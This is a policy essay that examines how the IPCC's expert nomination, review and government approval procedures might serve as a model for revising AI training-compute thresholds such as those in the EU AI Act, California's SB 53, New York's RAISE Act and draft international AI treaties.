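# The IPCC's author selection and line-by-line approval as a model for revising AI compute thresholds

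## How the IPCC works and why AI compute thresholds need revising

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 member governments that commissions assessments of published climate research but does no research of its own. Independent scientists write its reports, and governments then go through the short summary of each report line by line until they agree on every sentence.

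A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in a law or treaty, above which an AI developer takes on duties such as publishing a safety plan. Some treaty proposals would forbid training above the threshold altogether. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters had in mind. It has to be revised using evidence that few people outside the field can judge, and governments have to be willing to write the result into law. The IPCC has combined specialist evidence with government consent for almost four decades, which is why people who write about AI governance keep returning to it.

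### The IPCC and the route of a report

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988. Its founding task was to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact, and possible responses, including elements for a future convention (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Any WMO or UN member country can join. The member governments meet in plenary as the Panel, which decides the budget and programme of work, and they elect a Bureau of scientists to lead that work. Funding comes from the WMO, UNEP and voluntary contributions, mostly from governments.

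The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gases. In each assessment cycle, each working group produces one volume, and a Synthesis Report then combines their findings. The IPCC completed its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) in 2023 and is preparing the Seventh (AR7).

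An appendix to the IPCC's governing principles sets out how it prepares a report (IPCC, 2013). Work starts with a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate candidates for the meeting, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects the participants. The Panel then decides whether to prepare the report and, if so, agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments therefore have a say before the chapters are written, and the chapters must follow the plan governments agreed.

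A coordinating lead author runs each chapter and lead authors write its parts. The working group's Bureau selects both from experts nominated by governments and observer organisations and from others known for their publications. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. They state their confidence in a fixed vocabulary, called calibrated language, with terms such as "medium confidence" or "very likely".

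Three rounds of review follow:

- Experts review the first draft. They normally get eight weeks, and the minimum is six unless the Panel decides otherwise.
- Experts and governments review the second draft together, for at least eight weeks. The first draft of the Summary for Policymakers (SPM), the short text that governments will later approve, goes out in the same period. Each government sends back one integrated set of comments.
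- Governments alone send written comments on the final draft of the SPM, ahead of the session that approves it.

Review editors, normally two to four per chapter, oversee how authors handle comments and may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. Once the Panel has accepted a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The two reviews of the full text together take at least fourteen weeks, excluding drafting.

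Some of these safeguards are fairly recent. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. According to its own overview, the IPCC responded in 2011 with a protocol for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy that covers authors, review editors and the leadership.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse the report at the end of this process. The IPCC has three grades of endorsement, which outsiders often confuse even though they give governments very different amounts of control over the text.

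Approval, the strictest grade, applies to the SPM and means that the text has been through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". The assessment's authors take part in the session, and the coordinating lead authors advise on whether the summary remains consistent with the chapters. A government can argue for different wording but is not supposed to get a sentence that the chapters do not support.

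Adoption goes section by section, roughly a page or less at a time. The IPCC uses it for the longer part of the Synthesis Report and for the overview chapters of its methodology reports, which give guidelines for counting emissions.

Governments accept the full chapters without discussing the wording, because the chapters are too long for a plenary to debate. Acceptance is their declaration that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must describe the report as accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail".

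Once the chapters are accepted, authors may change them only for minor editing or to make them consistent with the SPM, according to an IPCC factsheet. They must list the consistency changes in writing. The summary may not depart from the chapters, but if governments have agreed on wording in the summary, the authors may have to adjust the chapters to match. Because all governments can attend the working group session, the Panel cannot reopen an SPM that a working group has approved. It can only note substantial disagreements and accept the result.

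An IPCC Technical Paper falls under none of the three grades. It restates, for a specific question, material that is already in the assessments. Experts and governments comment on a draft together for at least four weeks, and governments then get a final review of at least four more. The authors finish the text with the Bureau acting as an editorial board, and nobody approves it line by line. If a government's objection remains, the Bureau can have it recorded in a footnote. For a compute threshold, which needs frequent revision, this format may be as instructive as line-by-line approval, although a Technical Paper cannot introduce new evidence.

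### Training compute and the thresholds in force

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters, often many billions of them, by repeated arithmetic on very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The thresholds now in law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, or a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros.

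Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they have to choose which models to examine before they know what those models can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties on advanced AI and found that most use training compute to make that choice. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also practical to regulate because it comes from physical chips made by a small number of companies, and an outsider can count the operations or deny access to the hardware. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom the review cites at length, call the compute threshold an "initial filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny but does not certify that the rest are safe.

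The first step is the weak point. Scaling laws are observed regularities, and the researcher Sara Hooker has argued that they make compute an unreliable proxy for risk. People also disagree about what to count. A count of the compute used in the main training run misses later improvements to the model and any extra compute it uses when answering questions. Compute remains the main criterion largely because the alternatives are harder to measure. There is no standard measure of training data quality, algorithms are hard to quantify, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before they train it.

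The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has that figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which partly makes up for a threshold that is out of date. The amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold matters more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as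 Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models above 10^26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same number, according to a guide to the law from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it would regulate large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An amendment to bring it closer to California's law followed on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

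New York originally used compute to decide which companies count as "large" developers with additional obligations. The amended law uses revenue instead, with the line at $500 million a year as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law still uses compute to determine which models it covers, but for the heavier duties legislators chose a criterion that does not depend on algorithms.

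| Instrument | Compute threshold | What it triggers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with additional duties | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, heavier for developers above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, heavier for developers above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
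| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed |

Most treaty proposals would set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list starting points of 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and others) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some proposals add further tiers. Under Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. These proposals come from people who broadly share the same worry, so the ten-thousandfold spread suggests that the choice of number depends on judgement about acceptable risk at least as much as on measurement.

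### Why a fixed number drifts

Suppose that when legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, a developer needed about that much computation to build a model capable of planning a serious cyberattack. Two years later, better training methods and data allow a developer to build a model with the same ability using a tenth of the computation. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but the compute presumption does not apply to it because its developer used only 10^24 FLOP.

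To keep covering that ability, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24. The efficiency-adjusted threshold is the amount of compute now needed to achieve what the original threshold achieved when it was set, and the algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which it shrinks in a year. The tenfold fall in the example is roughly the pace that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited for the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, though estimates vary a good deal.

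The need for revision is clearest when the threshold is a ban. A cap on training compute is meant to keep capability below some level, but better algorithms let developers exceed that level while staying under the cap. A government that wants to hold capability at that level must therefore keep lowering the cap, which makes some training runs unlawful that were lawful a year earlier. Lowering the cap also makes it less accurate, because a less skilled developer using two-year-old methods will now cross it with a model much weaker than those it was meant to prevent. More universities and small firms will fall under the rule, and they will object.

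A second trend suggests moving the threshold the other way. Developers spend more on training each year, and better hardware makes each operation cheaper but no more productive, so more models pass a fixed threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that he expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A regulator who wants the rule to cover only the few most advanced models would raise the threshold, while one concerned with a fixed level of danger would lower it.

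Article 51 does not quite settle which of the two the EU has in mind. It tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, in the light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that they "reflect the state of the art". Algorithmic improvements point to lower thresholds, while increased hardware efficiency arguably points to higher ones. Two honest experts could read the same data on efficiency and recommend opposite changes. Whoever appoints a body to revise thresholds needs to settle this question for it, or its experts will end up choosing the policy themselves.

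Revision would also have to be frequent. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties to their treaty meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue for revision as often as every couple of months, which is less time than the IPCC allows for its two reviews of a full draft.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

People had already suggested copying the IPCC when Ho and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities developed the idea in 2023. They described four possible international institutions, including a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They named the IPCC as a model for the commission, alongside the corresponding bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer.

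Ho and colleagues had serious doubts about their own suggestion. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, whereas climate scientists had an established discipline behind them. The IPCC assessment that the paper uses for comparison had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. If governments nominated the AI experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would have no comparable body of settled science to protect them from political pressure. Ho and colleagues mentioned line-by-line approval in a footnote, as an option if legitimacy were the main concern. Overall, they concluded that AI might move too fast for the full model and that looser, less authoritative advisory panels might work better.

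The paper also assigned consensus-building and standard-setting to separate institutions. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, modeled partly on aviation and nuclear agencies, would write the standards. A threshold review body would span both roles, since it would assess evidence and the outcome would be a number in a rule. The IPCC offers a precedent only for assessing the evidence.

Governments first tried a lighter approach than the IPCC's. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, considers it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. But he argues that gathering evidence and forming a consensus are different tasks, and that in 2025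 no institution was doing the second. He proposed that NeurIPS, the largest academic conference in the field, run pilots based on the IPCC's methods. His proposal keeps the IPCC's deliberation among scientists but leaves out governments. Scientists might well reach agreement sooner that way, but ministers would have little reason to feel bound by the result.

Scholefield and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. They proposed a treaty with a compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt development. The scheme relies on governments, and crossing the threshold triggers all its other measures.

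The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which draws on the IPCC's example. Bommasani noted in 2025 that the panel's function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might have jeopardized its role. In September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

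The nearest thing yet to an official request for a body that works on thresholds is a statement of 21 September 2026 signed by twenty-two leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but does not mention compute. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency and specifies no technical thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union backs the initiative despite American resistance; Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

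France did join a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with five other governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its signatories promise to develop common technical standards, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The American and Chinese governments did not sign this one either, nor did Google and Meta.

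No international body exists to review AI compute thresholds, and no government has committed to creating one, so nobody can observe how IPCC procedures would work for that task. The available evidence is how each procedure has worked for the IPCC, and what the International AI Safety Report, the UN AI panel and the EU's scientific panel have done at the corresponding step.

### Speed, credibility and political acceptance

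Three tests apply at every step, from the mandate to the timetable. One is speed, measured from the decision to review a threshold to the day a new number takes effect, and compared with how long algorithmic progress takes to make that number outdated. A careful answer that takes five years would be useless for a quantity that may change tenfold in two. The IPCC's recent record is somewhat worrying here, since its governments have deadlocked over the timetable for AR7.

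For a revised compute threshold to be credible, specialists who took no part in the review should be able to trace the number back to the evidence, see how uncertain it is, and check that neither a government nor an AI company chose it.

Political acceptance means that governments write the revised threshold into their own law and keep it there even when it hurts a domestic company. The United States and China matter most because their companies train most of the models that a threshold would cover.

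## Deciding whether the body advises or sets the threshold

The governments that create a threshold review body will have to decide whether to ask its experts for an estimate, a list of options or the threshold itself. The IPCC provides options. Its authors describe what would follow from different choices, and governments choose.

In its procedures, the IPCC defines the Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The Principles Governing IPCC Work, the organisation's basic rules, require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may discuss scientific and economic facts that bear on a particular policy. Most people know the rule as "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive".

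The IPCC's 1988 mandate, which Bommasani quotes, was broader and asked for a review "and recommendations". In 1990 the UN General Assembly made a separate committee of governments responsible for negotiating a climate convention, and the IPCC's 1998 Principles confirmed its narrower role. The General Assembly has since placed a similar restriction on the UN AI panel, asking it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

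### How IPCC authors stay neutral

Authors mostly comply by making their statements conditional. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming states that net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero around 2050 in model pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It does not tell anyone to reach net zero by then. A government can approve that sentence even if it rejects the 1.5°C goal, and governments that accept the goal can use the sentence to find the date for net zero.

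Authors also present ranges of scenarios. The physical science volume of AR6 used five, ranging from rapid cuts to a rough doubling of emissions by 2050, and recommended none of them. It also tabulated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit from the start of 2020 and still have a particular chance of staying below a particular temperature. The figure was 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 400 billion for a two-in-three chance, and 1,150 billion for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. This table is probably the closest thing in the IPCC's work to a list of compute thresholds.

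Governments insist on the rule for practical reasons. They approve each summary by consensus, so a single government that disliked a recommended policy could hold up the whole text. In climate negotiations they also bargain over who cuts emissions and who pays, and few would want scientists to settle those questions beforehand. The rule does not stop readers from treating a conditional finding as an instruction. Britain wrote net zero by 2050 into law the year after the 1.5°C report, and campaigners now cite the date as a scientific requirement.

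A compute threshold is harder to keep neutral because someone has to pick a single number for the law. If the law gave a range from 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a company planning a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could not know whether it would be covered.

### An estimate, a menu or a number

The narrowest mandate would be to estimate only the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The adjusted threshold would then be T ÷ g^t, where T is the original threshold, g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years since governments set the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the historical gain at threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

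Even this task involves some value judgements. To measure efficiency, the experts must hold some level of performance constant. Progress in answering exam questions may run faster or slower than progress in finding software vulnerabilities, so the experts' choice of which ability to track is also a choice about which danger matters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a broad set of capability tests, in which the threshold would move whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Because such tests are imprecise, the paper also calls for "a substantial safety margin". The size of that margin depends on how much risk people will accept.

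Legislators could write the formula into the law, so that each new estimate changed the threshold automatically, much as some countries raise pensions in line with the official inflation rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act allows updates but contains no such formula. Automatic adjustment would be fastest, but whoever estimates g would in effect set the threshold, and companies would start to lobby over g.

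With a somewhat wider mandate, the body would present governments with several candidate thresholds. For each, it would estimate how many models and developers the rule would cover, how many dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and how much compliance would cost. Governments would then choose one, as they do with the carbon budgets.

Suppose that lowering a threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would require examining forty more models at €1 million each, and that experts expect one of them to be dangerous. The change is worth making if catching that model prevents more than €40 million of harm. Experts can estimate how many models would be added and how many would be dangerous, though with wide margins of error. But they have no special authority on how much harm a society should tolerate, or how much it may burden the developers of thirty-nine harmless models to avoid that harm.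 If the threshold is a ban, the burden is much greater, because nobody can build the harmless models.

Experts who give governments a list of options also decide which options to include. This was fairly easy for the IPCC's carbon budgets because governments had already agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, so the experts could translate those goals into tonnes of CO2. Governments have not agreed on a comparable level of AI capability or risk, so a body reviewing compute thresholds would have to set the goals itself before translating them into compute.

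Published proposals also disagree on where an outright ban should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which focus on verification rather than thresholds. Of the other four, one would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. A better estimate of g would not resolve these disagreements.

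The widest mandate is to recommend a single number or to set it. A recommendation leaves the formal choice with governments, although a minister who rejects a published expert figure will have to explain why. If the body sets the number, its members become regulators who must decide both how much risk to tolerate and how much burden to place on harmless developers. Governments and companies would then have strong reasons to fight over who sits on it. The IPCC's good reputation offers little guidance here, since the IPCC earned it by leaving such decisions to others.

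### Global warming potentials

The IPCC does publish one kind of figure on which legal obligations depend. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, but disappears from the air far sooner. To add the two together, scientists use methane's global warming potential, which is the heat that a tonne of methane traps over a fixed period divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. In the Second Assessment Report it was 21 over a hundred years, so a country that emitted a million tonnes of methane would report 21 million tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent". With the Fifth Assessment Report's factor of 28, the same methane counts for a third more.

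Physics cannot determine how long the period should be. The Fifth Assessment Report called the choice a value judgement, because it depends on the weight people give to effects at different times. The Second Assessment Report gave methane a factor of 56 over twenty years, 21 over a hundred and 6.5 over five hundred. A government that cares most about warming in the next two decades would want the first figure, and one that cares about the distant future might want the last. The IPCC publishes factors for more than one period, and the parties to the climate treaties chose a hundred years.

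The parties also decide which edition is binding. Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, allows them to revise the factors, but a revision applies only to target periods agreed after it. The unit of measurement therefore doesn't change while a country is working toward a target it has already accepted.

| IPCC assessment | Published | Methane factor (100 years) | Parties' decision | First required use | Lag from publication to use |
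|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1995 | 21 | 1997 | 2008, start of the first Kyoto target period | 13 years |
| Third | 2001 | 23 | None | Never | None |
| Fourth | 2007 | 25 | 2011 | 2015, developed countries' emissions inventories | 8 years |
| Fifth | 2013 | 28 | 2018 | 2024, first reports under the Paris Agreement | 11 years |

The thirteen years in the first row overstate the delay somewhat, since developed countries were using the 1995 factors in routine reporting before 2008. But the time between publication and the parties' decision grew from two years to four and then to five. The IPCC had replaced the Fifth Assessment's factors three years before the first Paris reports were due at the end of 2024.

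The delay did little damage for methane. The factor rose by a third in eighteen years, and negotiators could reasonably prefer a stable unit to an up-to-date one. Delay would do much more damage to compute thresholds. With a threefold yearly gain, a two-year delay would leave a threshold nine times too high, and the eight years that the Fourth Assessment's factors took would leave it about 6,600 times too high. After those eight years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should have fallen to roughly 1.5 × 10^21.

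Throughout this period the parties kept the hundred-year horizon for national reporting, so the value judgement was settled. The IPCC regularly supplied new figures, but the parties still took years to adopt them. The climate record suggests that revising compute thresholds quickly would require somebody with the power to put a new figure into effect between treaty conferences, even after governments have agreed on a tolerable level of risk.

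The Kyoto rule on later target periods does seem worth copying. A large training run takes months and costs a great deal, and a developer who began one lawfully could fairly complain if the threshold dropped below it partway through. Applying each revision only to runs that start after it would avoid this, but some runs already under way would escape the new threshold.

### Rules for counting

IPCC methodology reports are even closer to regulation. They provide default values for governments to use, such as how much methane to assume per cow where nobody has measured it. Developed countries have had to use the 2006 guidelines since 2015, nine years after publication, and the Paris Agreement's reporting rules extended this requirement to all parties. In 2021 the parties left the IPCC's 2019 update optional.

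The guidelines specify how a government should count its emissions but not how much it may emit, so they can be detailed without breaking the neutrality rule. Compute thresholds need a similar manual. The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and most of that work would not count if the definition were read literally. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. They also set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

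Counting compute is the part of the job that governments could most safely hand to experts, because specialists can check a counting rule and argue about it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But a decision to include such further training would bring more models under the regulation, just as a lower threshold would.

### Who may change the number in draft AI treaties

Several draft AI treaties go further than the IPCC and give a technical body some power over the threshold itself. The most detailed is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on a website named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes the same case. The conditional AI safety treaty by Scholefield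 and colleagues relies on existing national institutes.

| Draft | Who may change the threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | States review it at least once a year; an agency, still to be negotiated, would adjust it | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An expert panel that meets regularly | None given |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body's Director-General for 30 days in urgent cases, then an Executive Council | Consensus of the Council, initially the United States and China, each with a veto |
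| If Anyone Builds It | The Director-General for 30 days in urgent cases, then a 15-member Executive Council | Consensus or, failing that after 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting |

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24. The technical body tests the models that developers train within these limits, partly to find out whether the limits need revising. If delay would pose a security risk, its Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments both approve it. The articles are less clear about whether a non-urgent change takes effect if neither government responds. One article has the body propose changes, while another lets it make changes itself, subject to a veto.

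Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If the two governments cannot agree, the old threshold returns, and each year of deadlock makes it weaker as algorithms improve. The draft contains two partial remedies. It bans most research into better algorithms, which should slow this weakening if governments can enforce the ban. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, so either country can already stop such a run without changing a threshold. The lower limit is therefore the main concern, because developers need not report anything below it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, by the draft's estimate.

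The version from If Anyone Builds It avoids deadlock by voting. Its Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and ten members make a quorum. If only ten attended and all voted, six could approve a binding new threshold after a day's discussion, even against the United States and China, though the outvoted governments might not obey it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this problem for a related limit, on the size of chip clusters that lack built-in devices for enforcing agreed rules. No mechanism could stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring such a limit, so the paper predicts that states will renegotiate the limits continuously and need some form of consensus. The same reasoning applies to a training threshold, because a majority vote can change the text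 but the countries where the training takes place still have to enforce it.

The other drafts leave more open. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes specify the threshold, revise it, decide how to calculate it and add criteria other than compute. This is a lot of discretion for a group with no stated procedure for resolving disagreements. They also consider China's membership essential, but China has no official national AI safety institute. Researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work, and the draft does not say which of them would represent China.

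Miotti would let the future agency lift the ban on the most powerful systems once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build them safely. Deciding what is safe enough is about as large a value judgement as a technical body could be given. Until the agency exists, states would discuss changes at their yearly meetings. *Taking control* (2023), a related set of policy proposals, includes the same arrangement. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that convening an expert panel leaves open how the panel should arrive at a number, so they turn to capability tests.

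National and EU lawmakers have been more cautious than the treaty drafters, letting scientists advise but leaving the decision to an executive authority. As Scholefield and colleagues note, President Biden's executive order left revision to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left it to a state agency. In the EU, the Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. This reverses the default that Scher and colleagues chose, because the new threshold stands if the politicians do nothing.

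## Nominating and selecting the experts

Once a threshold review body has a mandate, it needs experts to carry it out. At the IPCC, governments do much of the nominating, and the scientists they have elected to the Bureau select from the candidates. Governments can therefore shape the pool, but none has a formal right to put a particular person on a chapter or keep one off it.

### From the call to the author list

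The IPCC began looking for AR7 authors on 7 March 2025, about a week after governments agreed the outlines of the three working group reports. Its Secretary asked member governments, observer organisations and Bureau members for names (IPCC 2025, August letter to governments) and gave them until 17 April to reply (IPCC 2025, public call).

In each country, one office, called the national focal point, collects the names of candidates. Applicants to Britain's focal point, which is in the energy department, had to email a form and a CV of at most four pages by 10 April, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). Focal points differ in how much they filter. Hughes reports in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* that a small British panel reviewed 154 applications for the Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) and forwarded all of them. Other governments convene expert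 committees, and some send no names. Adam Standring notes in *Participation*, a chapter in a book edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), that national selection can become a political fight, sometimes over whether an expert is likely to agree with government policy.

Observer organisations are universities, research networks and other bodies that the Panel has admitted to its sessions. They can nominate anyone, and Future Earth, an international research network, nominated several of the AR7 experts. Bureau members can also make nominations.

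Each working group's Bureau then selects the experts with help from its technical support unit, a small professional staff. According to Hughes, the units begin with measures of scientific standing such as citation counts and the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Some Bureaux also ask respected scientists about unfamiliar younger candidates, or contact possible chapter leaders informally. Under the IPCC's rules, Bureaux should aim for a range of views and expertise, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before.

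The three Bureaux presented their selections on 2 July, eleven weeks after nominations closed. On 18 August the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 experts from 3,771 nominees.

| Assessment | Nominees | Experts selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR5 | 3,598 | 831 | 23% |
| AR6 | 2,858 | 721 | 25% |
| AR7 | 3,771 | 664 | 18% |

Nominations rose by about a third between AR6 and AR7 while the number of places fell. This gave the Bureaux more freedom to balance their teams, but it also left more rejected candidates, who would struggle to find out why they were not chosen. Standring welcomes the published totals but finds the process opaque, because outsiders cannot tell how formal criteria, informal contacts and national filtering combine to produce the final list.

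The 664 experts are the coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. The review editors also report in writing to the governments' session on how the review went.

Contributing authors do not go through this selection process. Lead authors can ask anyone for a passage, a graph or a set of data, and people can also send in material without being asked. The lead authors may edit, merge or amend what they receive. The report lists contributors by name.

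The AR7 authors were due to hold their first meeting in early December, about nine months after the call for nominations. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a compute threshold would be more than twice as high as it should be after those nine months, before drafting had even begun. A threshold review body would do better to appoint experts for a term of several years and call on them for each review.

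### Who can block whom

| Who | Power over the author list | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel, meaning all member governments | Elects the Bureau, agrees the outline, gives general guidance and reviews the selection | Has no vote on individual names |
| National focal point | Decides whom its government nominates | Cannot stop an observer organisation or Bureau member from nominating the same person |
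| Observer organisation | Nominates its own candidates | Takes no part in selection |
| Working group Bureau | Selects or rejects each candidate and checks for conflicts of interest | Must report to the Panel on how far it met the criteria |
| Coordinating lead authors and lead authors | Enlist contributing authors | Cannot appoint lead authors |

The Bureau comes closest to having a veto, since it can reject any government's candidate without that government's consent. Governments have more influence earlier, when they elect the Bureau and agree the outline, which determines what expertise the authors will need. If governments omitted a chapter on illegal training runs from a threshold review, for example, the Bureau would have no reason to recruit experts in detecting them.

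Governments also have practical influence outside the selection rules. IPCC authors are unpaid, and the Secretary's letter put a lead author's workload at several months, plus meetings. Governments and observer organisations normally cover their own experts' travel. A government that employs an expert can refuse to give them the time.

### What happened to American nominations

The usual American nomination process was still running in September 2024, when the State Department and the US Global Change Research Program invited scientists to apply through a federal website as authors for the IPCC's special report on cities. PI-CASC, a climate research centre in Hawaii, announced the invitation in its *Open Call for Author Nominations* (2024).

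The following February, the Trump administration stopped American officials from attending the meeting in Hangzhou, China, that agreed the AR7 outlines. The United States had not missed a plenary since the IPCC began in 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. NASA ended its contract to run the technical support unit of Working Group III and abolished the post of its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, who co-chairs the group. The State Department cancelled the federal nomination process, as Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reported, and the government nominated nobody for AR7.

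Ten American universities and research institutions were already registered as IPCC observers, so they could nominate experts without going through the US government. They formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. On 20 March the alliance opened a website where researchers could put themselves forward until 4 April. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) encouraged applicants to use the government's process as well, which suggests that the organisers did not yet know whether the government would run one.

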